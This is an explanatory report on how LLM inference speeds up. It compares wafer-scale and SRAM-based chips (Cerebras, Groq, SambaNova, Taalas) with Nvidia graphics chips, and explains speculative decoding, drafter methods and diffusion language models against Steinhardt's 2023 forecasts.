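Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes one chip from the whole wafer, a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side. As Cerebras (2026) explains in *How Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second*, its WSE-3 chip has 900,000 small processors, or cores. The chip also has 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among the cores. SRAM is the fast kind of memory that graphics chips use only for their caches.

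Together, the cores can read 21 petabytes per second, over 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The wafer could read its entire memory in 2.1 microseconds, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes.

Fast memory also makes small batches much less wasteful. On an H100, about 300 requests must share each reading of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. The newest Cerebras wafer is rated at 250 petaflops and has a memory bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. With two bytes per weight, Erdil's formula puts the wafer's break-even batch at about six requests. The true number is probably lower, because the rating is for work in which the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

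However, the chip reaches its headline bandwidth only when every core reads at once, so that figure overstates what one user gets. A token passes through one layer at a time, and only the cores holding that layer can work on it. Each core has about 49 kilobytes of memory and needs 2.1 microseconds to read all of it. Reading the 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one after another could therefore take up to 170 microseconds per token, which would allow about 6,000 tokens per second. Cerebras reports 2,100 to 2,500 for this model, so more than half of the time must be spent on something other than reading memory.

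### One token's path through the wafers

Cerebras hasn't disclosed how many wafers GPT-5.6 Sol needs, but it has disclosed the number for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras runs it on about 20 CS-3 systems, each with one wafer, and stores the weights at half a byte each.

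Cerebras splits the model between layers, so each wafer holds a few complete layers. The cores that hold the first layer multiply the numbers that represent the latest token by their small blocks of weights and combine their partial sums. The result then moves to the cores that hold the next layer. Kimi has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses nine per token. All of a layer's experts are on the same wafer, so choosing among them requires no traffic between machines.

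After a wafer computes its last layer, it sends only the intermediate result to the next wafer. For example, a result of 8,000 two-byte numbers takes up 16 kilobytes. The last wafer produces the new token, which goes back to the first wafer to start the next pass.

Artificial Analysis measured Kimi on Cerebras at 981 tokens per second, or 1.02 milliseconds per token. If each pass produced one token, each wafer would have about 51 microseconds to compute its layers and send the result onward. Cerebras uses speculative decoding with Kimi, so a pass probably takes longer. If each pass produced two tokens on average, each wafer would have about 100 microseconds.

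At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1.33 milliseconds per token. Cerebras describes its pipeline as repeating up to 750 times per second, which would mean one token per pass. That description may be simplified. If the service also accepts drafted tokens, its passes take longer than 1.33 milliseconds.

Adding wafers would not make either model faster, because a token must still go through every layer in order. They would only provide room for more weights or users. Cerebras divides each matrix among cores on the same wafer, whereas operators of graphics chips divide it among separate chips.

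Latency may matter more than memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on Nvidia* considers eight Nvidia B200 chips running GLM-5, an open model that reads about 21 gigabytes of weights per token. The chips have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, enough to generate 3,047 tokens per second for one user. In practice graphics chips are far slower, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency rather than bandwidth.

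Cerebras' own results also suggest that reading weights is not the main limit on its speed. It reported 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Kimi uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token but runs at almost the same speed. If reading weights took most of the time, Kimi should be much faster. The comparison is rough because the two results are 18 months apart and the software has changed.

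### How many users fill the pipeline

A token is on one wafer at a time, so if one customer had all 20 wafers, 19 would be idle at any moment. Twenty customers could keep every wafer busy without slowing one another down, because each would be using a different wafer.

The pipeline can be divided more finely, down to single layers. James Wang, Cerebras' director of product marketing, told VentureBeat that each layer can serve a different user. A model with 60 layers would need about 60 users to keep every layer busy, and more if each layer processed a small batch of users at a time.

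Those users need memory for their caches. At half a byte each, Kimi's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill 12 wafers. Twenty wafers have 880 gigabytes, so at most 380 are left for caches and everything else. If Kimi's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, at about 70 kilobytes per token, a text of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes. The 20 wafers could hold about 54 such texts, nearly one per layer. With a cache as large as Mistral Large 2's, they could hold only ten, and many layers would be idle.

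Using more wafers helps only by freeing space that the weights took up on each one. *Token economics* (2026) notes, for racks of graphics chips, that splitting a model by layers helps with weights but not with caches. If an operator spreads the layers over twice as many wafers, each wafer stores half as much of every user's cache. But keeping twice as many wafers busy takes twice as many users, so the total cache on each wafer stays the same size.

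Capacity is so limited because a standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, while the memory beside a graphics chip uses one transistor and a capacitor. At six transistors per bit, the wafer's 44 gigabytes would take about 2.1 trillion of its 4 trillion transistors, yet that is only a little over half the capacity of an H100's main memory.

Because of this limit, Wang said, Cerebras can't offer six other large models while it serves Kimi. The company initially reserved Kimi for large business customers, partly because a single user of a public service could occupy the whole cluster. Wang put Cerebras' prices in the middle to upper part of the range for graphics chips, but said the company would not compete with cheap services that run Kimi at 20 tokens per second.

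If those prices cover Cerebras' costs, the wafers offer a much better trade-off between speed and cost than Steinhardt's rule implies. The fastest service on graphics chips ran Kimi at about 146 tokens per second, so Cerebras was 6.7 times as fast. Under the rule, each token would cost 2.6 times as much at that higher speed. However, prices from a company trying to win customers are weak evidence of its costs, and Cerebras published no price for Kimi.

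### Groq, SambaNova and Taalas

Groq also keeps weights in SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. Its first chip had only 230 megabytes. Nvidia signed a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq in December 2025 and now sells the Groq 3, which has 500 megabytes, in racks of 256 chips. A model the size of Kimi would need about 1,000 of these chips, or four racks, for its weights alone.

Each Groq chip has so little memory that a model must be divided very finely, which on graphics chips would mean long waits at every exchange of data. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, describes how Groq avoids much of this waiting. Before the model runs, a compiler schedules every calculation and data movement, and the chips then follow that schedule without having to decide what to do next. Taneja and colleagues found that most of the delay in an exchange between graphics chips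 came from checking that every chip was ready, so a fixed schedule addresses the main source of delay.

The highest reported speed for Groq 3 is 3,431 tokens per second, on Gemma 4 31B with a text of 100,000 tokens. That is over 400 times human speed, but it is a company figure for a fairly small model. Such figures call for some caution. Groq advertises a time to first token of under 10 milliseconds, but an independent test by Artificial Analysis in July 2026 measured about 130 milliseconds on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Network delay may explain part of the difference.

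SambaNova's design keeps more memory capacity but generates text more slowly. Its SN40L chip, from 2023, has 520 megabytes of SRAM, 64 gigabytes of the fast memory that graphics chips use, and a connection to up to 1.5 terabytes of slower memory. The weights of large models stay outside the processor, and the SRAM mainly holds intermediate results, so the chip can run many operations in a row without sending those results out to memory. In 2025, SambaNova served the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 16 of these chips. Artificial Analysis measured about 195 tokens per second, or 23 times human speed, which was very fast for that model at the time. The slower memory also lets an operator keep several models ready and switch between them, which is difficult on Cerebras' wafers.

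Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its first chip, the HC1 (February 2026), so the chip doesn't load them from memory. A small amount of SRAM holds the cache and any fine-tuning. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, or 2,000 times human speed.

In exchange for that speed, the chip can run only one model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, but companies now replace their best models almost that often. Taalas also had to round the weights coarsely, which lowers the quality of the answers. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, each with a different part of the model in its circuits.

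The table compares the four designs. The third column counts only the weights, at half a byte each except for Taalas.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for a trillion parameters | Highest speed reported, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on the chip | 12 | 981 on Kimi K2.6, measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB on the chip | 1,000 | 3,431 on Gemma 4 31B, company figure |
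| SambaNova SN40L | 0.52 GB on the chip, 64 GB beside it | 8, using the memory beside the chip | about 195 on DeepSeek-R1, measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion weights in the circuits | 125 | about 17,000 on Llama 3.1 8B, company figure |

These speeds can't be used to rank the chips because the models differ greatly in size. The Cerebras result is the strongest for a large model because an independent company measured it and the model was among the best open models of its time.

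### The CS-4 and Cerebras' targets

Cerebras announced its next system, the CS-4, on August 18, 2026, and planned to ship the first units that quarter. Each has three wafers. StorageReview lists 44 gigabytes of memory per wafer, the same as before, but about twice the bandwidth. Much of the improvement comes from more electrical power. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) explains that converters half a millimetre from the wafer deliver nearly twice as much as before, which lets the cores run faster.

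Cerebras says the CS-4 generates tokens up to twice as fast as the CS-3 and produces up to ten times as much total output per watt. It also advertises speeds up to 30 times those of graphics chips. That comparison uses GPT-OSS-120B, a relatively small open model from OpenAI, for which the company reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user.

Cerebras's most ambitious claim for the CS-4 is more than 1,000 tokens per second, or 120 times human speed, on models with over 10 trillion parameters. In *Introducing Cerebras CS-4*, Cerebras (2026) describes this figure as an extrapolation from internal tests. The system cuts the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds. At half a byte per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill 114 wafers, or 38 CS-4 systems. With a 2-microsecond delay, the crossings between wafers would take about 0.23 milliseconds per pass, which fits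 within the one millisecond available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second.

If a model that large had 100 layers of equal size, though, each would need 50 gigabytes, more than a wafer can hold. Cerebras would have to split layers between wafers, and some of the traffic that now stays within a wafer would have to travel over slower links.

Cerebras aims for its CS-5 to generate 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models in 2027, and 10,000 on smaller ones such as Gemma 4 31B. At 5,000 tokens per second, each token takes 0.2 milliseconds. If a model were spread over 100 wafers, 2-microsecond links between them would use up all of that time, so Cerebras would need faster links, fewer wafers or several tokens per pass. The CS-6, which has no announced date, will stack denser memory on the wafer so a model needs fewer systems.

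Long prompts require a lot of arithmetic, which is not the wafers' main strength. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* found that an earlier wafer did less arithmetic per watt, and per unit of silicon, than leading graphics chips. When Artificial Analysis sent Kimi a 10,000-token prompt, the complete response took 5.6 seconds. Writing the 500-token answer at 981 tokens per second took about half a second, and the rest of the time went to reading the prompt and reasoning.

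The CS-4 can therefore leave prompt processing to other chips, such as AMD's or Amazon's, and receive the finished caches from them. Gimlet, a cloud company, plans to combine Cerebras wafers with graphics chips in this way. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that the two companies already run a joint system for private customers. Their goal is 3,000 tokens per second.

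### Which chips run OpenAI's fast tiers

OpenAI has Ultrafast tiers for three models. GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras CS-3 systems, and GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI has not named the hardware for GPT-6.1 Sol, which got its tier on October 9.

The third tier probably runs on Nvidia chips too. It offers up to 8 times the standard speed for 6 times the price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra's tier has the same speed and price multiples and the same maximum of 300 tokens per second, while Cerebras' tier offers up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI also launched the new tier in all its supported regions at once, which would be easier with widely available chips than with scarce ones.

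OpenAI had access to a much faster kind of chip but still used Nvidia's for its next flagship. It remained interested in wafers, having agreed early in 2026 to buy computing capacity from Cerebras in a deal reportedly worth more than $20 billion. Limited supply of the faster chips may be the main reason, since OpenAI offered the first tier only to selected customers until capacity grew. Another reason is flexibility, since an operator can, as Harris points out, move Nvidia chips between training and serving models as demand changes.

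### What this means for the 2023 post

Steinhardt expected large speed-ups to come from dividing matrices among many ordinary graphics chips. Operators rarely did this in 2023, but he thought they would start once waiting for answers became a bottleneck. He also listed better chips as a source of speed, but his hardware table covers only Nvidia's graphics chips.

He was right that a model can be split into small pieces across many processors. A Cerebras wafer spreads each layer over thousands of cores that hold small blocks of weights, which is close to his scheme but with cores in place of graphics chips. Groq divides models among hundreds of separate chips. His formula left out the delay each time the parts exchange results, which Cerebras aims to reduce with short wires and Groq with a fixed schedule.

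Ordinary graphics chips have been slower than the 1,400 or so tokens per second implied by his estimate for GPT-3. The fastest reported speeds for large models on Nvidia chips are 230 to 300 tokens per second, while Cerebras has reached 750 to 981. His forecast of 125 times human speed, about 1,040 tokens per second, is therefore within reach for large models mainly because of a kind of chip he did not consider.

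The gap between the two kinds of hardware is smaller than Cerebras' comparisons suggest. Cerebras ran Kimi 6.7 times as fast as the fastest company then selling that model on graphics chips, but that company may not have tried to maximise speed. Cerebras' speed on Kimi is about four times the vLLM team's 230 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3.2, a model two thirds the size of Kimi.

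## Producing several tokens per pass

Faster chips shorten each forward pass. A service can also get more than one token from each pass, whereas Steinhardt's estimates assume exactly one. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. For a single user, this typically delivers text two to five times as fast with no loss of quality. Diffusion language models instead fill in a whole block of text at once and correct it over several passes. Google's version writes nearly 1,500 tokens per second on one H100, but it is less accurate than the ordinary model it came from.

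The speeds testers measure on commercial services already include the gains from any drafting the company uses, so adding those gains to the measured speeds would count them twice.

### Draft, check, accept or reject

A large model can check several tokens in little more time than it takes to write one, because the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. Speculative decoding repeats the following steps:

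1. A small draft model writes g tokens, one after another, and records how likely it thought each possible token was.
2. The large model runs once over the text and the draft. This gives its own probabilities for each drafted position and for the position after the draft.
3. Working from left to right, the program compares the two models' probabilities for each drafted token. It always keeps a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did. If the large model considers the token less likely, the program keeps it only some of the time.
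4. At the first rejection, the program throws away that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities.
5. If it keeps the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Each pass therefore yields at least one token and at most g + 1. In one example, a 97-million-parameter model wrote a 38-token sentence in nine passes using a 6-million-parameter drafter.

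The example comes from *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, who developed the method at Google. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same method and described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). Stern and colleagues had already made a model guess and check several tokens at once in 2018, but their method worked only if the model always picked its most likely token. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) used the name eight months before Leviathan and colleagues did, for a way to speed up models that turn one text into another. The Google and DeepMind papers added a rule for accepting guessed tokens that also works when a model picks tokens at random.

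### Why the output stays the same

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they assign to the possible tokens. Speculative decoding doesn't change those probabilities, although the words may differ from one run to the next.

Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "cat" too often, so the program keeps "cat" only 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time. It always keeps "dog", which the draft model proposes too rarely. Whenever it rejects "cat", it writes "dog" instead. The final probabilities are:

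- "cat": 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6
- "dog": 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

These are exactly the large model's probabilities.

The general proof works the same way. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The program keeps a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so the chance that it drafts x and keeps it is

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Accepted proposals produce token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), which is less than p(x) wherever the draft model proposes x too rarely. After a rejection, the program draws the replacement in proportion to these shortfalls, max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The shortfalls add up to the total chance of a rejection, so the replacement step adds exactly p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), bringing the total probability of x to p(x).

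The proof holds for any draft model, so a bad one wastes time but can't make the text worse. Chen and colleagues tested the method on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with drafting and 45.1% without. They attribute such small differences to rounding and random sampling.

An operator can also give up the guarantee for more speed. Leviathan and colleagues tried a looser rule under which no token could become more than ten times as likely as it would be under the large model. They calculated that this would raise the speed-up on a translation task from 2.5 times to 5 times. A customer would have trouble detecting this change.

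### How many tokens a pass yields

The acceptance rate, a, is the chance that the program keeps a drafted token, given that it kept all the earlier ones. It equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities, the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens. In the example with "cat" and "dog", it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

If a is the same at every position, the first drafted token survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on. Adding the one token that every pass guarantees, the expected number of tokens per pass is

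1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this comes to 3.36 tokens. If each draft step takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, a full round takes 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the speed-up is 3.36 / 1.2 = 2.8.

The table gives the speed-up for other acceptance rates and draft lengths, at the same 5% cost per draft step.

| Acceptance rate | 2 drafted tokens | 4 | 8 | 16 |
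|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Long drafts help only when the drafter is very accurate. If the acceptance rate is a, each pass yields at most 1 / (1 − a) tokens on average, however long the draft. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, that limit is five tokens.

A larger draft model has more of its guesses accepted but takes longer to produce them. Leviathan and colleagues sped up T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on one of Google's TPU v4 chips with one request at a time. For translation, a draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made T5-XXL 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters had a rate of 0.82 but made it only 1.7 times as fast. Even a table of which word tends to follow which, with an acceptance rate of about 0.2, made translation 1.25 times as fast.

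Chinchilla was a harder case because DeepMind spread it over 16 TPU v4 chips. An ordinary pass took 14.1 milliseconds, 20 times Steinhardt's estimate of what the same model could achieve on A100s. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model would make a poor drafter because communication delays between chips, which also limit large models, made it slower on 16 chips than on four. They trained a 4-billion-parameter drafter with only eight wide layers, which needed few exchanges between chips and took 1.8 milliseconds per token.

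With four drafted tokens, Chinchilla's speed rose from 71 to 175 tokens per second on programming problems, or from 8.5 to 21 times human speed. On news summaries, it reached 133 to 143 tokens per second. Judging by the timings, each pass yielded about 3.7 tokens of code but 2.8 of a summary. The speed on code was higher than the chips' memory bandwidth would allow at one token per pass. Drafting also spreads the communication delay over several tokens, because the chips exchange results for the whole draft at once.

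### Better drafters

Chen and colleagues' drafter predicted tokens from the text alone. Later methods also give the drafter the large model's internal results, which already contain much of the information needed to predict the next few tokens.

Medusa adds several small output layers, called heads, to the large model. Each head predicts a different future token, and all the heads run at once. EAGLE uses a small network to predict the large model's internal state at the next position, converts that state into a token and repeats the process. Its predictions are better because each one takes account of those before it, but it has to make them one at a time. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compared the methods on Vicuna-33B, an open model. On three kinds of task, EAGLE made generation 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast, Medusa 1.9 to 2.2 times and a separate draft model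 1.3 to 1.8 times.

Developers can also train the drafter along with the model, an approach called multi-token prediction. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3 throughout pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. According to *The next generation of speculative decoding*, the drafters in DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4 still produce tokens one after another, which limits how far ahead they can usefully guess.

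Block drafters avoid this limit by predicting many tokens in one step. *DFlash* (2026) uses a five-layer network that fills in up to 16 positions at once and receives the large model's internal results at every layer. On Nvidia H200 chips, it made the open model Qwen3-8B 4.7 to 6.1 times as fast on maths and code when the model always chose its most likely token. EAGLE-3, the latest version of EAGLE, made it 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. The internal results accounted for much of DFlash's speedup, since a similar drafter without them gave only a two- to threefold gain.

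A block drafter that chooses each token independently may mix words from different continuations. If the next words could be "of course" or "no problem", it may draft "of problem". *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a very small second step that goes through the block from left to right. Once it has chosen "of", it makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. On Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, DSpark increased the average number of accepted tokens by 27 to 31% over EAGLE-3 and by 16 to 18% over DFlash.

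DSpark can be added to a model after pre-training. DeepSeek did this, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by first training the drafter while leaving the main model unchanged. It then kept training the drafter as the main model changed, so that the guesses stayed accurate. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) compared DSpark with a multi-token prediction module on a 285-billion-parameter model, using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Across six maths and coding tests, DSpark raised output 2.7- to 3.8-fold, compared with 1.8- to 1.9-fold for the module, which drafted three tokens at a time.

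| Drafting method | Model | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draft model (Leviathan and colleagues) | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | 1 TPU v4, one request | 2.3–3.4 |
| Separate draft model (Chen and colleagues) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 16 TPU v4s, one request | 1.9–2.5 |
| EAGLE-3 (*DFlash*) | Qwen3-8B | H200 | 1.8–2.2 |
| DFlash (*DFlash*) | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200, one request | 4.2–5.1 |
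| DFlash (*DFlash*) | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200, 32 requests | 2.4–2.8 |
| Multi-token prediction (*TeleChat to Xing4*) | 285 billion | Ascend 910C | 1.8–1.9 |
| DSpark (*TeleChat to Xing4*) | 285 billion | Ascend 910C | 2.7–3.8 |

With the large speed-ups, small models on ordinary graphics chips can exceed Steinhardt's higher forecast. On a single B200, DFlash raised Qwen3-8B from 230 tokens per second to 1,175, which is 141 times human speed. *The next generation of speculative decoding* also credits the method with helping Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed exceed 1,000 tokens per second.

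### Busy chips and unpredictable text

Drafting uses arithmetic capacity that is mostly idle when a graphics chip serves one user. When the chip serves many users, drafted tokens compete with other users' tokens for that capacity. With B requests and K drafted tokens for each, the model has to check B × K tokens in every pass (LMSYS, 2026).

On an H100, arithmetic starts to limit speed at about 300 tokens per pass for a dense model with short texts. A service that drafts four tokens for each request processes five positions per request, so it reaches that limit with only 60 requests at once. Beyond that point, every rejected token delays some request. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the large model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it produces, which is about 50% more arithmetic per token than without drafting.

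This explains why the gain on Qwen3-8B in the table falls by nearly half between one request and 32. Long texts should delay the decline, because the chip then spends much of its time reading each user's cache, and one read of the cache is enough to check a whole draft.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from drafting at small batches because different tokens use different experts. If each token used one expert in 32 at random, checking five positions would mean reading almost five times as many expert weights as producing one token. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Gemma 4 26B, which has 25 billion parameters and uses 4 billion per token. On one H100 with a single user, multi-token prediction raised its speed only about 1.5-fold, from 204 to 303 tokens per second.

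The speed-up depends as much on how predictable the text is as on load. Code contains many stock phrases, so a drafter predicts it more easily than open-ended conversation. The model also accepts fewer drafted tokens when it samples more randomly. On a set of competition maths problems, DFlash's speed-up for Qwen3-8B dropped from 5.6 times to 3.6 times when the model sampled its tokens instead of always taking the most likely one.

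Errors also accumulate along a draft. vLLM (2026) reports that when DSpark drafts seven tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first is kept more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%. A constant acceptance rate of 0.7 would give 8% for the last token, so the simple formula fits this case quite well. It implies about 3.1 tokens per pass, though each pass must process eight positions.

DSpark therefore estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checks only those likely enough to justify the computation at the current load. The fifth token of a predictable request can take priority over the first token of an unpredictable one. In one example, it checks the best 11 of 21 drafted tokens. On eight Nvidia B300 chips handling from 1 to 256 requests at a time, varying the number of tokens checked worked at least as well as any fixed number the vLLM team tested.

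### Results in production

DeepSeek previously used multi-token prediction with one drafted token, which can yield at most two tokens per pass. In results DeepSeek published from live traffic, Cheng and colleagues report that DSpark made each user's text arrive 60 to 85% faster on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 57 to 78% faster on V4-Pro, at the same total throughput. This added almost nothing to the cost per token, whereas a 60 to 85% speedup under Steinhardt's rule for dividing up chips would raise it by 26 to 36%.

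DSpark helped especially at high speeds. When DeepSeek tried to guarantee 120 tokens per second on V4-Flash or 50 on V4-Pro, the old system could handle far less traffic, and DSpark made that drop less steep.

These gains are smaller for someone running the model alone. Price found in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark* that, for a single user on two to four of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 cards, DSpark was only 15 to 25% faster than the model's built-in drafting. DeepSeek's comparison holds total throughput constant, so its percentages also reflect that DSpark wastes less capacity when the system is busy.

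### Long reasoning

Drafting can save the most time when a model reasons before answering, because the model may write thousands of tokens before the user sees a result. This reasoning seems somewhat harder to predict than a direct answer. With reasoning turned off, DFlash made Qwen3-8B 6.1 times as fast on a standard set of maths problems, and each pass yielded 7.9 tokens. With reasoning turned on, it was 4.6 times as fast and each pass yielded 5.8 tokens.

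Those results are for a model that always picks the most likely token. With random sampling, DFlash sped up Qwen3's reasoning by 3.6 to 4.0 times across maths and science questions. On the hardest maths set, the speed-up for the 8-billion-parameter model was about the same with reasoning as without.

DFlash's standard drafters were trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens and became less accurate on longer ones. For one model, the researchers fixed this by training the drafter further on 1,600 long examples. Measuring a drafter only on short answers may therefore overestimate how much it helps with long reasoning.

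Longer drafts still help on difficult maths, with diminishing returns. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tested a related method on problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. Increasing the draft block from 4 to 16 tokens raised output on the 2024 problems from 4.3 to 7.0 tokens per step. Checking several alternative drafts at once gave about 8.6 tokens per step, or 6.8 with random sampling.

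### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model begins with a block of random tokens and improves all of them together. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, works as follows:

1. It reads the prompt and stores the results in a cache, as an ordinary model does.
2. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. In each pass, it predicts every position from the prompt and the current state of the whole block, including later words. It settles the tokens it is most sure of and keeps revising the others.
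4. When it is confident enough about the block, it adds the finished text to the cache and starts the next block.

The process takes up to 48 passes per block but usually about 12, so each pass yields about 20 tokens. On an H100, a pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, less than three times as long as an ordinary pass through Gemma 4. The model therefore averages nearly 1,500 tokens per second for one user, nearly 180 times human speed. As with drafting, predictable text is faster to generate. The model wrote solutions to school maths problems at about 1,870 tokens per second and solutions to competitive programming problems at 950.

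Google made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 26B, using less than 10% of the original's training tokens. The model first learned to repair damaged blocks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good answers and trained it to finish in fewer passes, which raised its output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass.

The conversion reduced quality. The table includes Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception that Google tested at high reasoning effort through its public service. The last row is the average number of tokens per answer divided by the speed, so it excludes the time to read the prompt.

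| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B with drafting | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 303 | 600 |
| AIME 2026, competition maths | 69.1 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.2 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 69.1 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, reasoning | 47.6 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 7,207 | 3,882 |
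| Approximate seconds per answer | 2.7 | 24 | 6.5 |

DiffusionGemma answers in about a ninth of the time Gemma 4 takes, partly because it writes less. Its shorter reasoning may also account for some of the lost accuracy. When it writes one token at a time, which it can still do, it scores 84.2 on the maths test, so writing in blocks causes much of the accuracy loss on that test. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) reports that Google recommends the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

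Part of the problem is that the model chooses the tokens in each pass independently of one another, which is also what causes "of problem" in drafts. Later passes can fix the resulting errors, but no larger model checks the output. *d3LLM* (2026) compared several diffusion models with EAGLE-3 on Llama 3.1 8B, using a score that combines speed and accuracy. EAGLE-3 scored highest, and the researchers attributed this to its checking step. DFlash combines the two approaches by using a small diffusion model only to write drafts.

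### The wait for the first token

A diffusion model's first word isn't ready until the whole block is finished. After reading the prompt, DiffusionGemma takes about 0.18 seconds to write a block of 256 tokens in 13 passes. Ordinary Gemma 4 produces its first token in about 5 milliseconds, but it has written only 36 tokens after 0.18 seconds. The delay would matter mainly for very short replies.

Inception's *When Every Millisecond Matters* gives a time to first token of under 300 milliseconds for its Mercury models. If the model reasons first, the user waits longer for the answer itself. An Inception customer, a search company, reports a median generation time of 0.9 seconds with the newer Mercury 3 and a total response time of 2.2 seconds.

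### How far diffusion can go

Diffusion is even more sensitive to load than drafting. DiffusionGemma processes about 13 positions for every token it produces, and a single request puts 256 positions into each pass. Google found that ordinary Gemma 4 began to produce more total output than DiffusionGemma at about 32 simultaneous requests. The software for larger batches was not yet well tuned, so that number may rise. For now, diffusion suits customers who want quick answers more than operators who want the cheapest tokens.

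Inception's models show that diffusion also works at a larger scale. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second for that model and compares its quality with that of two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mercury 3 followed on October 19, 2026. It is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of tests. A company that builds web agents found that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 live browsing tasks, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

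Customers may see lower speeds. Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2 at about 65% of Inception's figure, and Google's results were lower still. *Mercury 2.5 770 tok/s Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5 at about 780 tokens per second, 70% of Inception's figure. If Mercury 3 falls short by similar proportions, it would run at about 690 to 750 tokens per second, or 83 to 90 times human speed.

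That would match the maximum speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast tier, on ordinary graphics chips and at a small fraction of the price. Mercury 3 costs $0.70 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $50 at standard speed. Buyers who can accept a model weaker than the leading ones now pay less for speeds like this, although Steinhardt expected them to cost more.

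## Hidden reasoning and what thinking speed means

Faster chips and drafting shorten the time each token takes, but a user's wait also depends on how many tokens the model writes before its answer. A model that writes 10,000 hidden tokens at 50 tokens per second takes more than three minutes to begin its answer, even though it generates text at 6 times the speed of human thought.

"Thinking speed" could therefore mean at least four things: total tokens per second, visible words per second, problems solved per hour, or the work a model does within one forward pass. The multiples of human speed in the earlier tables use only the first.

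### Effort settings

While reasoning, a model may split a problem into steps, try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Each hidden token takes as long to generate as a visible one because both require the same kind of forward pass.

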